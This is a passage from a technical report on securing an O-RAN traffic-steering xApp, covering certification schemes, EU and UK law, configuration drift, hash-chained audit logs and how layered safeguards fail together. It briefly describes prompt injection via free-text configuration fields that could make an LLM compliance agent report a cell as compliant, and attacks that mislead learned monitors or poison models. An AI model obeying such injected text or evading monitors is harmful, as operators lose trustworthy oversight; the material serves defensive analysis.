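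An attacker can also trigger the fallback deliberately to degrade service. Al-Eryani shows that someone who can push the network to the trigger point can force a handover to the fallback at any time, and that no monitor reading the same channels can prevent it. The fallback may then have to run for hours. Before admitting the xApp, the operator should let the fallback control the 1,000 phones through a full busy evening. If too many calls drop, the operator has to improve the fallback or add capacity before relying on the switch.

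## Checking compliance with standards, certificates and law

The operator now has its own evidence about the steering xApp from signatures, tests, monitors and limits. A regulator or business customer may also ask whether the network meets requirements written by someone else. Compliance checking compares a product or network with those requirements, so it can miss any risk they don't cover.

### From a requirement to a certificate

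An O-RAN requirement leads to a certificate in four steps:

1. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's security group turns a threat into a requirement. For example, attackers can hide a malicious library in a software package, so every delivery needs a complete list of components.
2. The group writes a test case for the requirement.
3. A laboratory runs the test on one version of a product and keeps the evidence.
4. If the product passes an agreed set of tests, the laboratory or a separate certification body issues a certificate.

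The second step produces test cases like those in ETSI's June 2025 edition of the O-RAN security tests. A test case lists the requirement, the threats behind it and the components it applies to, followed by the procedure, the expected result and the form of the evidence. For example, to check an xApp's list of software components, the tester compares it with the software and reports every omission. Other tests check that the list has a valid signature and gives the right software version.

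With these references, a reviewer can trace a test result back to the threat, provided the documents match. ETSI's 2025 editions do not always match, because the tests cite requirements from the clause on component lists, which ETSI left void. A laboratory needs another version of the requirements to trace those tests.

A test can also be narrower than its stated purpose. One test is meant to verify that a central log server stores security records in a tamper-proof way. The tester tries to log in with invalid credentials, with an account that has too few rights, and with a revoked account. The server passes if it refuses all three and records the attempts. The tester never tries to change a record, so a server could pass even if an administrator with a valid account can rewrite the logs.

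Each test evaluates one device or system, and the equipment around it may be real or simulated. Therefore, even if a RIC and an O-DU both pass, they may not be secure when connected to each other.

The tests for xApps cover little of what matters for traffic steering. The 2025 edition's chapter on xApps deals with signatures and identifiers. Its chapter on machine learning covers only data poisoning, in about a page. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's description of the July 2026 version mentions new tests for encryption, certificates, the fronthaul and logging, but none for AI models.

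The requirements go much further than these tests. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's February 2026 overview lists adversarial training, differential privacy, explainable models and "robust AI/ML models" as mandatory. It also lists measures that hide a model's energy use and response time, from which an attacker might infer how the model works. A laboratory can check from a supplier's records whether adversarial training took place, but it cannot pass or fail a model for robustness until someone specifies the attack and the acceptable harm. The operator's claim that 20 hostile phones can move no more than 10 others in a minute specifies both.

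### SCAS, NESAS and the O-RAN certificate

A security assurance specification (SCAS) collects the requirements and test cases for one type of network product. 3GPP writes these documents for mobile equipment. The catalogue by 3GPP (2025) contains general requirements and tests, along with rules for tools and documentation. Other documents cover the base station, including versions split into central and distributed units. They include tests of whether a base station encrypts its signalling with phones and protects it from alteration.

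The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, runs the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), which uses these specifications. Auditors examine how a manufacturer develops and maintains its products, and an accredited laboratory tests a particular product against its SCAS. Operators can use both reports when deciding what to buy. Participation is voluntary, although a contract or national law can require a certificate. Germany's Telecommunications Act, for example, requires certification of critical components before operators of certain high-risk networks first use them. The German cybersecurity agency, the BSI, runs a national version of NESAS.

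Operators asked the O-RAN ALLIANCE for a similar way to have third parties test O-RAN products. In response, it is developing a Security Assurance Program with the GSMA. In July 2026, the O-RAN ALLIANCE published its first SCAS, for the O-RU, and a security certificate for that unit. The SCAS selects the requirements and tests that apply to an O-RU from the general O-RAN documents. The certification documents add a form for declaring which security functions a product supports and a template for the test report.

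| Part of the network | Specification for security evaluation | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base station, including split versions | 3GPP SCAS | Available |
| O-RU | O-RAN SCAS and certificate | Published in July 2026 |
| O-DU | O-RAN SCAS | Drafted; publication due in October |
| SMO | O-RAN SCAS | Planned |
| Near-real-time RIC and xApps | No O-RAN SCAS announced | Operator has to arrange its own evaluation |

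The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *Inside O-RAN specification development* (2026) announced in August that the O-DU document was among 67 awaiting approval, which still had to pass a 60-day review of intellectual property rights and a board vote. The organization published 66 documents on 11 October, five of them with new titles, according to its *News & Events*. The announcement's summary does not name the documents, so an operator should check that the O-DU document is in the specification catalogue before asking suppliers to comply with it.

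An SMO specification could also cover the non-real-time RIC and perhaps how it handles rApps, but it would be less relevant to the steering xApp. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* identifies a related gap in guidance on how operators should buy and install third-party xApps, rApps and models, and exactly what these are allowed to do. An operator can still commission tests of its RIC. The CCI Testbed's documentation, for example, lists the near-real-time RIC as within the scope of its security testing.

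It may also take time for NESAS to adopt the O-RAN specifications. The O-RAN ALLIANCE designed its O-RU document so that NESAS and the BSI's scheme could use it. GSMA (2025) published version 3.0 of its list of adopted specifications in September 2025, ten months before the O-RU document appeared. An operator that wants a NESAS evaluation of an O-RU should therefore ask whether the GSMA has since added the document to its list.

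A future certification scheme for xApps would have to account for frequent updates. If a certificate applied to one exact version and the supplier released a new model every month, the certified model would be in service for about one month. A scheme could instead certify the supplier's update process, but this would provide less evidence about each model's decisions.

### 3GPP's study of AI security in the RAN

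In 2022, 3GPP studied the security of models for energy saving, load balancing and handover management in the RAN. The November draft of 3GPP's *Study on the security aspects of Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)* (2022) examines phone users' privacy and resistance to data poisoning.

On privacy, the draft says the data may include a phone's location and predicted route. It expects the data to carry temporary identifiers and stay inside the 3GPP network, without reaching third parties. A third-party xApp complicates that assumption because another company's code reads the measurements, even if the data never leave the operator's RIC.

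The draft acknowledges that poisoning with false data could cause outages or waste resources, but it proposes no security requirement against it. The effect of an attack depends on the algorithm, which 3GPP does not standardize, so the draft leaves countermeasures to whoever implements the model.

The draft also argues that an attacker may be unable to tell how well an attack is working. This is doubtful for traffic steering, because someone who controls 20 phones can see which cells serve them and how their data rates change, then adjust the false reports. The attacker would not see every effect on other customers, but could learn enough to improve the attack.

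The sections for solutions and conclusions were still empty in November. 3GPP's *Presentation of Report to TSG* (2023) submitted a later version for approval in May 2023 and listed no outstanding or contentious issues. Version 18.0.0 followed in June, but 3GPP's record of the study lists no specifications derived from it. An operator should read the final version for its conclusions. If a supplier says its model "complies with 3GPP", the operator should ask which specification it means, since compliance with the data formats is little evidence that a model resists false data.

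### Draft profiles from NIST and guidance from ETSI

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a Cybersecurity Framework that organizes security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each function contains outcomes, such as an up-to-date inventory of software. A profile applies these outcomes to one type of organization or technology.

NIST's *Open Radio Access Networks (O-RAN) CSF Profile for Federal Agencies* (IR 8623, 2026) appeared as an initial draft on 17 September and was open for public comment until 2 November. It describes how components that meet the O-RAN security specifications help an agency achieve the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF). US federal agencies that deploy O-RAN must include it in their risk management, and the profile is meant to help them do this. A commercial operator can use the profile as a checklist.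 If an outcome has no matching O-RAN function, the operator has to achieve it another way, for example through staff training.

NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), or IR 8596, applies the same framework to AI. The preliminary draft from December 2025 covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and countering attacks that use AI. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST planned to follow it with an initial public draft in 2026. An operator can use the O-RAN profile to examine the platform and the AI profile to examine the model, but neither sets criteria for passing or failing the steering xApp.

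ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) is closer to the xApp's function because it covers vulnerabilities and countermeasures for telecom uses of AI, including load balancing and handover management. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements that a laboratory could certify against.

### Binding law and voluntary schemes

A standard becomes binding when a law, licence or contract requires it, but meeting a standard does not by itself satisfy the law. ETSI disclaims any warranty that the security test specification is sufficient or conforms to any law.

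For an operator and supplier in the European Union (EU) or the United Kingdom (UK), the main rules are:

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Legal force and dates |
|---|---|---|
| National laws under the EU's NIS2 Directive (2022/2555) | Operator | Binding; member states had to apply them from 18 October 2024 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) | Supplier | Binding; reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
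| EU AI Act (2024/1689), rules for high-risk systems | Supplier and operator, if the model is high-risk | Binding; originally from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation and national ePrivacy laws | Operator, and a supplier that handles personal data | Binding; the Regulation has applied since 25 May 2018 |
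| UK Communications Act 2003, as amended in 2021, and Security Measures Regulations 2022 | Operator | Binding; the Regulations took effect on 1 October 2022 |
| UK Telecommunications Security Code of Practice | Larger operators | Guidance that the regulator takes into account |
| O-RAN specifications, SCAS and NESAS | Companies that adopt them | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |

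#### European Union

An xApp that controls handovers is part of the systems an operator uses to provide its service, so its security falls under NIS2, although the directive does not single out RAN models. Article 21 requires the operator to take measures proportionate to the risk, covering supply-chain security, vulnerabilities and access control, and to have procedures for assessing whether they work. The steering xApp's admission and test records can serve as evidence for several of these duties.

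Article 23 requires an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The definition of an incident includes any event that compromises the availability of a service, even if there is no attacker. If a badly trained model cut off many customers, the operator might have to report it. Each country puts the directive into its own law, so the operator has to check the national rules as well.

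The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, so a company that sells an installable xApp in the EU is likely to count as a manufacturer under the Act. Manufacturers already have to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours of learning about them. From December 2027, new products will also have to meet security requirements for design, updates and component lists.

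The design requirements apply to a product sold before that date only if the manufacturer later modifies it substantially. Retraining a model might count as a substantial modification if it changes the product's intended purpose or affects its compliance with the security requirements. An operator that signs a long contract in 2026 should ask how the supplier will assess later models.

The AI Act applies directly to some network models. Annex III classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, defines that infrastructure using a list in another EU directive, which includes public communications networks. The recital describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure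 to function, such as fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

The steering xApp probably falls outside this category because its purpose is to balance load. However, Article 3 also defines a safety component as one whose failure endangers health or safety, so a regulator might argue that the xApp qualifies if a steering failure could block emergency calls. The operator's evidence that the limiter and fallback keep those calls working would then matter to the legal assessment as well as the technical one. The recital more clearly exempts a detector used only for cybersecurity, such as one that screens KPM reports for attacks.

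If the xApp counted as high-risk, Article 15 would require its supplier to address data poisoning and adversarial inputs. The operator would have to assign people to oversee it and keep any automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. For this category, the supplier could assess its own compliance without an outside laboratory. Because of the proposed delay, the operator should check the current consolidated text of the Act for the date these obligations start.

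Data protection law applies whether or not a model is high-risk. A KPM report that uses a temporary identifier is not anonymous if the operator can link that identifier to a customer. The ePrivacy Directive lets operators process traffic data to carry communications and manage traffic, but restricts who may handle the data. Sending raw reports to the supplier to improve its model would need a separate legal assessment.

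#### United Kingdom

UK law requires operators to identify, reduce and prepare for the risk of "security compromises". Section 105A of the Communications Act defines these broadly enough to include anything that compromises a network's availability, performance or functionality. A faulty model can therefore cause a security compromise even if nobody has attacked it. Operators must report any compromise that has a significant effect to the communications regulator, Ofcom, which can fine them up to 10 percent of relevant turnover.

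The 2022 Regulations place stricter duties on "security critical functions", those likely to have a material impact on the proper operation of the network or a material part of it. A RIC that controls thousands of cells would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether a single xApp that steers 1,000 phones would. The operator must keep, for at least 13 months, the data it needs to monitor access to these functions. It can store these access records separately from the phone measurements to avoid keeping 13 months of data on customers' movements unnecessarily.

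The Regulations also make the operator responsible for managing risks from its suppliers. The operator usually does this through contracts, for example by requiring an xApp supplier to report vulnerabilities and help investigate incidents. The accompanying code of practice describes technical measures and sets target dates that depend on the operator's size. Ofcom can ask an operator to explain why it has not followed the code, but breaching the code is not in itself an offence. The UK government's 2025 code for the cybersecurity of AI covers models throughout their life and is voluntary.

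### Configuration drift

A certificate or legal review describes the network at one point in time. The live settings can later move away from the approved ones, which is called configuration drift. For example, an engineer might switch off encryption on an E2 link to investigate a fault and forget to switch it back on. The equipment would keep its certificate, but the link would be open to eavesdropping and forged commands.

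To detect drift, a program reads the settings from the running equipment and compares them with an approved baseline. It can't rely on a file of intended settings, which may still list encryption as active after it has been turned off. If a difference has no approved change request, the program alerts an engineer or restores the setting. Automatic restoration suits an encryption setting, but could cause an outage if the program reversed an emergency change to a cell.

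The interval between checks determines how long an error can last. With one check a day, as many as 86.4 million KPM reports could cross the unprotected link before anyone noticed. With a check every five minutes, the maximum is 300,000. The O-RAN tests require components to log each change to their security configuration, including what changed, so the program can also react to the log entry without waiting for the next check.

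The operator has to compare both the limiter's settings and the base stations' recorded actions with its policy, because correct settings do not guarantee correct behaviour. For example, the limiter may be set to 50 handovers per 60 seconds while the base stations record 63. The limiter might be faulty, or a command might have bypassed it.

Permissions can also drift, and may be too broad from the start. In *Security of xApps*, a concept published by Deutsche Telekom, Grottendieck writes that an xApp registers with a file listing the ports, functions, messages and permissions it requests, and that the RIC grants the permissions without further verification. Grottendieck proposes automatically evaluating whether the requested permissions suit the xApp's task. A program could easily reject a request from the steering xApp to switch off cells, but a request for an extra measurement would be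 harder to judge, because the measurement might both improve forecasts and reveal where customers go.

### Evidence that an auditor can verify later

An auditor who arrives six months after an incident has to know that nobody has rewritten the records. One method links each record to the previous one with a hash. For record rₙ, the log computes

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

where H is the hash function. If someone changes an old record, its hash and all later hashes change. An insider who controls the log could recalculate them, so the operator should send the latest hash to an independent party every hour. The insider could then rewrite at most the last hour without leaving a mismatch.

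To check one record in this chain, an auditor would have to process all the later records up to the next hash held by the independent party. A hash tree makes this faster and reveals less customer data. The program hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, called the root. The operator gives the root to the independent party. For the xApp's 86.4 million daily reports, the tree has 27 levels above the records, because

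2²⁶ < 86,400,000 < 2²⁷

To prove that one report was in the log, the operator shows the auditor the report and 27 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 864 bytes of hashes in total. The auditor recalculates the root and compares it with the independent copy, without seeing anyone else's reports. The operator should add a secret random value to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess likely measurements and test the guesses against the hashes.

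This proves that a report has not changed since the operator recorded it, but not that the report was true or that the log is complete. If a base station falsifies a load figure, the tree preserves the false figure. Signed sequence numbers from the base station would expose missing reports, unless the base station itself left out an event and numbered the remaining reports consecutively.

For each compliance check, the operator should store the rule and its version, the setting or behaviour observed, the time, the software version and the result. A bare "pass" is of little use if the rule changes later. The operator can delete phone measurements when it no longer needs them and keep the hashes and the results of the checks. The auditor could then verify that those results have not changed, but could not repeat a check that needs the deleted measurements.

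### Automated compliance agents

Ordinary programs can check simple rules, such as whether encryption is on. But standards are long and change often, and someone has to turn each clause into a rule. A compliance agent uses a language model to do part of this work. It finds the relevant clause, identifies the setting it concerns, reads the live value and writes a finding that an engineer can review.

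The agent can make mistakes at each step. It may retrieve the wrong version of a standard. For example, the O-RAN ALLIANCE's July 2026 protocol specification changed support for two SSH algorithms from mandatory ("shall") to recommended ("should"). An agent using the previous version would wrongly report a violation if a product lacked either algorithm. The agent may also miss an exception in another clause, or assume that a protection is switched on because the product supports it.

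Even a small error rate can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose an agent checks 2,000 settings, of which 10 violate a rule. If it finds 90 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of the correct settings, the expected results are

true alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alerts: 1,990 × 0.02 ≈ 40

Only about 18 percent of the alerts would be real, and the agent would still miss one violation. These error rates are hypothetical. An operator can measure an agent's actual rates by planting known errors in a copy of its configuration and counting how many the agent finds.

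Missed violations are the greater danger if engineers treat the agent's report as complete. A safer design has the language model draft each rule once. An engineer compares the draft with the clause in the standard and tests it on a compliant and a non-compliant setting. An ordinary program then applies the approved rule, so the same setting always produces the same answer. When the standard changes, the agent can list the affected rules for review.

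An agent that reads live configurations is also exposed to prompt injection, because configuration files contain free text, such as a description of a cell. An attacker who can edit that text could make the agent report the cell as compliant, so a separate program should check the most important settings. The agent should have read-only access, because if it could change settings, a false finding or hidden instruction could cause an outage.

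### A compliance record for the traffic-steering xApp

The record below shows how the operator might document its decision on one version of the xApp. The results are hypothetical.

| Item | Basis | Evidence | Result | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package and component list | O-RAN requirements, version 15, by contract | SMO log; comparison with the installed files | Pass | Every delivery |
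| E2 encryption | Same requirements | Live setting; log of a refused unencrypted connection | Pass | Setting every five minutes; test after each update |
| Attack by 20 phones | Operator's own claim | Report on a two-week search for harmful inputs | Pass; at most 7 other phones moved in a minute | Every new model |
| Independent certificate | None for xApps | Operator's own test reports | Not available | When a scheme appears |
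| Cyber Resilience Act | EU law | Supplier's reporting contact and product assessment | Open; supplier has not explained how it treats retrained models | Before signing the contract |
| AI Act | EU law | Legal opinion on whether the xApp is a safety component | Probably not high-risk | If its use or the law changes |
| Incident reporting | National law under NIS2 | Names of responsible staff; exercise records | Pass; early warning ready in 5 hours | Every year |

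The open entry is more useful than a general statement that the xApp is compliant, because it shows the operator what to settle before signing. The record should also name the person who accepted each result and the exact model version. If the supplier delivers a new model, the phone-attack result is out of date, though the E2 setting may still pass.

### Wrong decisions by a compliant xApp

Suppose every item in the record has passed, and the operator then reassigns some of cell B's radio spectrum to another service. Engineers approve the change and update the configuration baseline. Cell A can still carry 200 megabits per second (Mbit/s), but cell B can now carry only 80. The steering model was trained on cells of equal capacity, so it compares only the percentage of capacity in use.

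Cell A is 70 percent full and cell B is 50 percent full. The xApp moves six phones, each using 2 Mbit/s, from A to B.

| | Cell A before | Cell A after | Cell B before | Cell B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (Mbit/s) | 140 | 128 | 40 | 52 |
| Share of capacity in use | 70 percent | 64 percent | 50 percent | 65 percent |
| Spare capacity (Mbit/s) | 60 | 72 | 40 | 28 |

The cells are now almost perfectly balanced by percentage, but the xApp has taken spare capacity from the cell that had less of it. Since the move, a customer in cell B can no longer start a 30 Mbit/s download without slowing others.

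An audit would find nothing wrong, because the software has a valid signature, the reports are true and the live settings match the new baseline. The xApp moved fewer than 50 phones, and neither cell was more than 80 percent full. No requirement covered cells of unequal capacity. The operator could add a requirement, for example, that the xApp must not move phones to a cell with less spare capacity unless those phones get better service. The operator would also have to test the model with unequal cells and include capacity in the data the model receives.

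## How the safeguards combine, overlap and leave residual risk

The xApp that took spare capacity from the smaller cell had a valid signature, stayed within its limits and met every written requirement. It was subject to many safeguards, but none addressed that mistake. An operator can look for such gaps by checking which safeguards address each threat.

### Threats against safeguards

In the table, "detects" covers both a test that reveals a weakness before admission and an alarm that goes off later. A dash means the safeguard does nothing useful against that threat.

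| Threat | Admission | Access control | Testing | Monitoring | Action limits and fallback | Compliance checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones send false reports | – | – | Detects | Detects | Limits harm | – |
| Phones create real congestion | – | – | Detects | Detects | Limits harm | – |
| A base-station unit understates its load | – | – | Detects | Detects | Limits harm in part | – |
| Someone forges commands on the E2 link | – | Prevents | Detects | Detects | – | Detects |
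| Another application alters the shared database | – | Prevents | Detects | Detects | Limits harm | Detects |
| Someone replaces the approved software | Prevents | – | – | Detects | Limits harm | Detects |
| The supplier signs malicious code or a poisoned model | – | Limits harm | Detects in part | Detects | Limits harm | – |
| The xApp copies subscriber data | – | Prevents | Detects | – | – | Detects |
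| An insider changes limits or permissions | – | Prevents | – | – | – | Detects |
| The model decides badly and nobody has attacked it | – | – | Detects | Detects | Limits harm | – |

Five of the ten threats have no safeguard that prevents them. Against those five, the action limits matter most, because they work even if nobody recognizes the attack. But they do nothing against data theft, forged commands that bypass the limiter, or an insider who changes the limiter's settings, all of which access control covers.

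The table describes what each safeguard can do, but a particular RIC may lack some of them. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* reports that most RIC implementations do not monitor how applications behave while they run. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026) proposes attestation as a new use case for O-RAN because the current specifications do not provide for checking an application's integrity at run time. If an operator's RIC has neither, the monitoring column does not apply. The remaining safeguards against a supplier's malicious code would be access control, the action limits and a test that may miss the attack.

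### Useful overlap and repeated checks

The four safeguards in the row on replaced software all check whether the software is the approved version. The SMO checks the signature, the cloud platform checks it again at startup, attestation examines the running program, and a compliance check compares the installed files with the approved ones. Having all four is useful because they catch a replacement at different times, but they would all still pass if the supplier had built a backdoor into the approved version.

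To judge an overlap, the operator can ask which single false fact would defeat both safeguards.

| Safeguards | What would defeat both | What the second one adds |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check by the SMO and at startup | A malicious approved version | Protection against a later replacement |
| 80 percent rule and load-based fallback trigger | A cell that understates its load | Little against a dishonest cell |
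| Handover limiter and a monitor of phones' service | A takeover of the RIC that runs both | A check on harmful moves within the limit |
| Laboratory report and a compliance record that cites it | A mistake in the laboratory's test | No new evidence |

The limiter and the service monitor work well together because the limiter caps the harm the xApp can do before the monitor reacts. If the limit is 50 moves a minute and the monitor stops the xApp within a minute, at most 50 phones are moved badly. If service declines so gradually that the monitor takes an hour to detect it, the xApp can make 3,000 moves first.

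### Why safeguards fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when a single fault or attack defeats several safeguards at once. The steering xApp's safeguards have at least four things in common.

| Shared part | What fails with it | A check that does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cell-load reports | Steering model, 80 percent rule, fallback trigger | The limiter's count of the phones it has sent to each cell |
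| RIC platform | Permission checks, KPM detector, limiter, attestation | Base-station settings that refuse certain commands |
| Signing authority | Package checks, updates, the xApp's identity | A file hash that the test team recorded and stored separately |
| Training records | Steering model, and any detector, digital twin or test set built from them | Tests on days and cells from the operator's own records; fixed limits |

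The RIC is the most serious of these because so many safeguards run on it. If an attacker takes over the part of a zero-trust system that decides who may do what, the attacker's orders look like approved policy, and the components that normally enforce the rules carry out the attack (*Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G*).

If a single signing authority issues both software signatures and application identities, an attacker who steals its keys can sign a malicious update and give a rogue program a valid identity. To limit this risk, the operator can use separate keys and staff for the two functions.

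Buying safeguards from different companies helps less than it seems to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers worked separately from the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found many shared failures. A steering model and a detector from two suppliers could also share a weakness if both were trained on the same weekday traffic.

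Using a different kind of measurement also has limits. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that different types of sensor in a vehicle share fewer causes of failure, but that designers often cannot eliminate these shared causes entirely.

### The effect of a shared cause on the numbers

Suppose three layers of defence each miss 10 percent of attacks. If they fail independently, the probability that all of them miss an attack is the product of their miss rates, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out:

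0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001

That is 0.1 percent, or one attack in 1,000. Now suppose that in 2 percent of attacks a shared cause, such as a false load report, defeats all three layers. Each layer still misses 10 percent in total, so its miss rate r in the remaining 98 percent of attacks follows from

0.02 + 0.98 × r = 0.10

r ≈ 0.0816

All three layers then miss

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ ≈ 0.0205

With the shared cause, 2.05 percent of attacks get through, about twenty times the first result, although testing each layer separately would still give 10 percent. The shared cause accounts for 97 percent of these successful attacks.

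The same calculation shows which improvements are worth paying for.

| Design | Attacks that every layer misses |
|---|---|
| Three layers with the shared cause | 2.05 percent |
| A fourth layer with the same shared cause, missing 10 percent | 2.00 percent |
| Three layers, with the shared cause halved to 1 percent of attacks | 1.07 percent |
| A fourth layer outside the shared cause, missing 50 percent | 1.03 percent |
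| A fourth layer outside the shared cause, missing 10 percent | 0.21 percent |

A mediocre safeguard that fails independently of the others reduces residual risk more than a good one that fails when they do. Dung and Mai (2025) reach a similar conclusion about methods for making AI systems safe in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. In their example, ten methods that each fail with probability 0.1 all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten cases if their failures always coincide.

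Engineers often describe this dependence with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default model in IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard. In the example above, the beta factor is 0.02 / 0.10, or 20 percent. *The impact of diversity upon common cause failures* cites a calculation for a system with three redundant components. A failure probability of 0.018 for each component would suffice if they failed independently, but with a realistic allowance for common causes, each needed a probability below 0.005.

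Layers can also fail together without sharing any part, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Eckhardt and Lee, whose work *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) reviews, offered this explanation for software. Suppose 10 percent of attacks are subtle and each layer misses 55 percent of those but only 5 percent of the others. Each layer still misses 10 percent on average, but all three miss

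0.10 × 0.55³ + 0.90 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 percent.

All of these figures are illustrative, because an operator rarely has enough data to measure how often its safeguards fail together. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and diversity in security* that probability is a valid tool for security as well as reliability. But a figure such as "2 percent of attacks" assumes a certain mix of attacks, and an attacker who discovers that a false load report defeats all three layers will change that mix by using it every time. The calculation is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how many attacks will succeed.

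Engineers can look for shared causes of failure by falsifying or switching off one shared part at a time in an emulator and recording which safeguards still work. If a false load report disables both the 80 percent rule and the fallback, the operator has found a shared cause without having to estimate its probability.

### Conflicts between safeguards

#### Encryption and inspection

IPsec encrypts E2 messages between the base station and the RIC, so nothing along the path can read them, including the operator's own monitoring equipment. The message inspector described earlier has to work after decryption because it searches readable text for known attack patterns.

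If the RIC decrypts the messages, the inspector runs on the platform it is supposed to protect. A separate gateway could decrypt and inspect the messages first, then re-encrypt them before sending them to the RIC. That would move this safeguard off the shared platform, but the gateway would hold keys and readable measurements for all 1,000 phones. An operator that chooses this design has to protect the gateway as carefully as the RIC.

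#### Delay and deadlines

Each check takes time. The University of Surrey's monitors fit within the steering xApp's one-second cycle, but an operator running an xApp with a 10 ms deadline would have to check only a sample of reports and rely more on fixed limits.

A slow monitor also cannot trigger the fallback. Egho-Promise, Udoh and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assurance in 5G-Advanced (3GPP Release 18)*, tested a monitoring system that took 20.1 seconds on average to detect an attack. In the earlier example, the fallback could recover from a load of up to 90 percent, and the load could rise by 2 percentage points a second. With a delay of 20.1 seconds, the trigger would have to be

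90 − 2 × 20.1 ≈ 50 percent

At that level, the fallback would be in control for much of an ordinary day. The operator should trigger the fallback directly from the cells' load counters and use slower monitors to decide whether to return control to the xApp.

#### Monitors that attackers can mislead

A detector that uses a learned model has the same kinds of weakness as the model it protects. Egho-Promise and colleagues cite work by Kwon and colleagues in which attacks designed to mislead anomaly detectors in the core network made the detectors much less effective. The operator's test team should therefore search for harmful inputs that mislead the steering model and the detector at the same time, because testing them separately could miss such inputs.

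The detector may also need more rights than the steering xApp. In the Surrey design, it writes the checked reports that other xApps read, so an attacker who takes it over can mislead all of them. *rApp/xApp Attestation* finds a related gap in ZTRAN, which uses dedicated xApps for authentication and intrusion detection but does not verify the integrity of xApps themselves. An operator should admit a security xApp by the same procedure as any other xApp. It should also add a simple rule that doesn't rely on machine learning, such as rejecting a load figure that changes faster than is physically possible.

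#### Blocking that an attacker can provoke

Automatic blocking is fast, but it lets an attacker cause an outage by imitating an attack. False alarms can also cause outages. Egho-Promise and colleagues recorded false alarms in 2 of 90 periods without an attack. At that rate, a system that checked the network every five seconds would raise about 384 false alarms a day.

One safeguard's response can also disrupt another. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) describes such chains of events at the Large Hadron Collider, where a magnet fault can release helium, which can lower the oxygen level in the tunnel and trigger an evacuation. In the running example, if forged reports made the RIC block a base-station unit, the cell's load reports would stop, and the limiter would keep approving moves based on the last figure it received.

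To reduce this danger, the limiter should refuse moves into any cell whose load report is more than three seconds old. The response to an alarm should also affect no more customers than the evidence justifies, so one phone's strange reports should not disconnect a unit that serves 100 phones.

### Attempts to score combined assurance

Egho-Promise and colleagues propose a "Security Health Score" that combines evidence from edge computers, the core network and private networks. A single score for all these safeguards would be easy to report to managers. They link each threat to a control and each control to a live measurement. For example, they link false telemetry to a data-integrity check, and that check to the number of mismatched hashes. An auditor can follow this chain from threat to evidence, which is useful whether or not the score is.

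In tests on an emulated network with nine kinds of attack, each run ten times, the system detected 86 of the 90 attacks, or about 96 percent. It used 13 percent more processor time and 21.4 percent more memory than the network without it. Its response was reported as 99.8 percent faster, but that is relative to a 4.1-hour figure for manual investigation taken from earlier literature.

The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The paper gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 95.6 to 97.8 percent for the detection rate. A standard calculation for 86 successes in 90 independent trials gives roughly 89 to 98 percent, and ten repetitions of the same attack are not fully independent. The experiments measured detection, speed and use of computing resources, but not whether a network with a higher score is safer.

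Any combined score depends on an assumption about how the parts relate. Take the three layers that each stop 90 percent of attacks:

| Method | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Average of the three layers | 90 percent |
| Independent failures | 99.9 percent |
| Shared cause in 2 percent of attacks | 97.95 percent |

The test results are the same in all three rows. An operator given a single score should ask for the formula and the evidence behind any assumption of independence.

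Chiu's supply-chain rubric uses the lowest grade as the overall grade instead of averaging, so a weak point stays visible. However, it leaves interface and platform security to the O-RAN specifications.

### Counting requirements to estimate residual risk

Residual risk is what remains after taking the existing safeguards into account. The July 2026 version of the O-RAN risk assessment captures it "by considering the applicable security requirements", according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE. The requirements document has contained the necessary cross-reference since February, when the O-RAN ALLIANCE added a table that maps threats to requirements. In outline, an assessor can work as follows:

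1. Rate how severe and how likely the threat would be without safeguards.
2. Find the requirements that address it.
3. Rate the threat again as if the product met them.

This is an improvement on a list that rates nearly every threat as if no safeguards were in place. But the announcement gives no rule for how far a requirement should lower a rating, and counting requirements can mislead. Several requirements address software replacement, including a vendor signature and its validation by the SMO, but they check the same fact. Several of the O-RAN ALLIANCE's mandatory AI requirements also concern hidden triggers, but a supplier could document all of them and still deliver a model with a trigger that no test has found.

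An operator can correct for this by lowering a rating only if a safeguard meets three conditions:

- It is switched on in the operator's own network.
- A test shows that it works against this particular threat.
- It does not depend on the same fact as a safeguard the operator has already counted.

The same conditions are useful with NIST's draft O-RAN profile.

### The assurance case for the traffic-steering xApp

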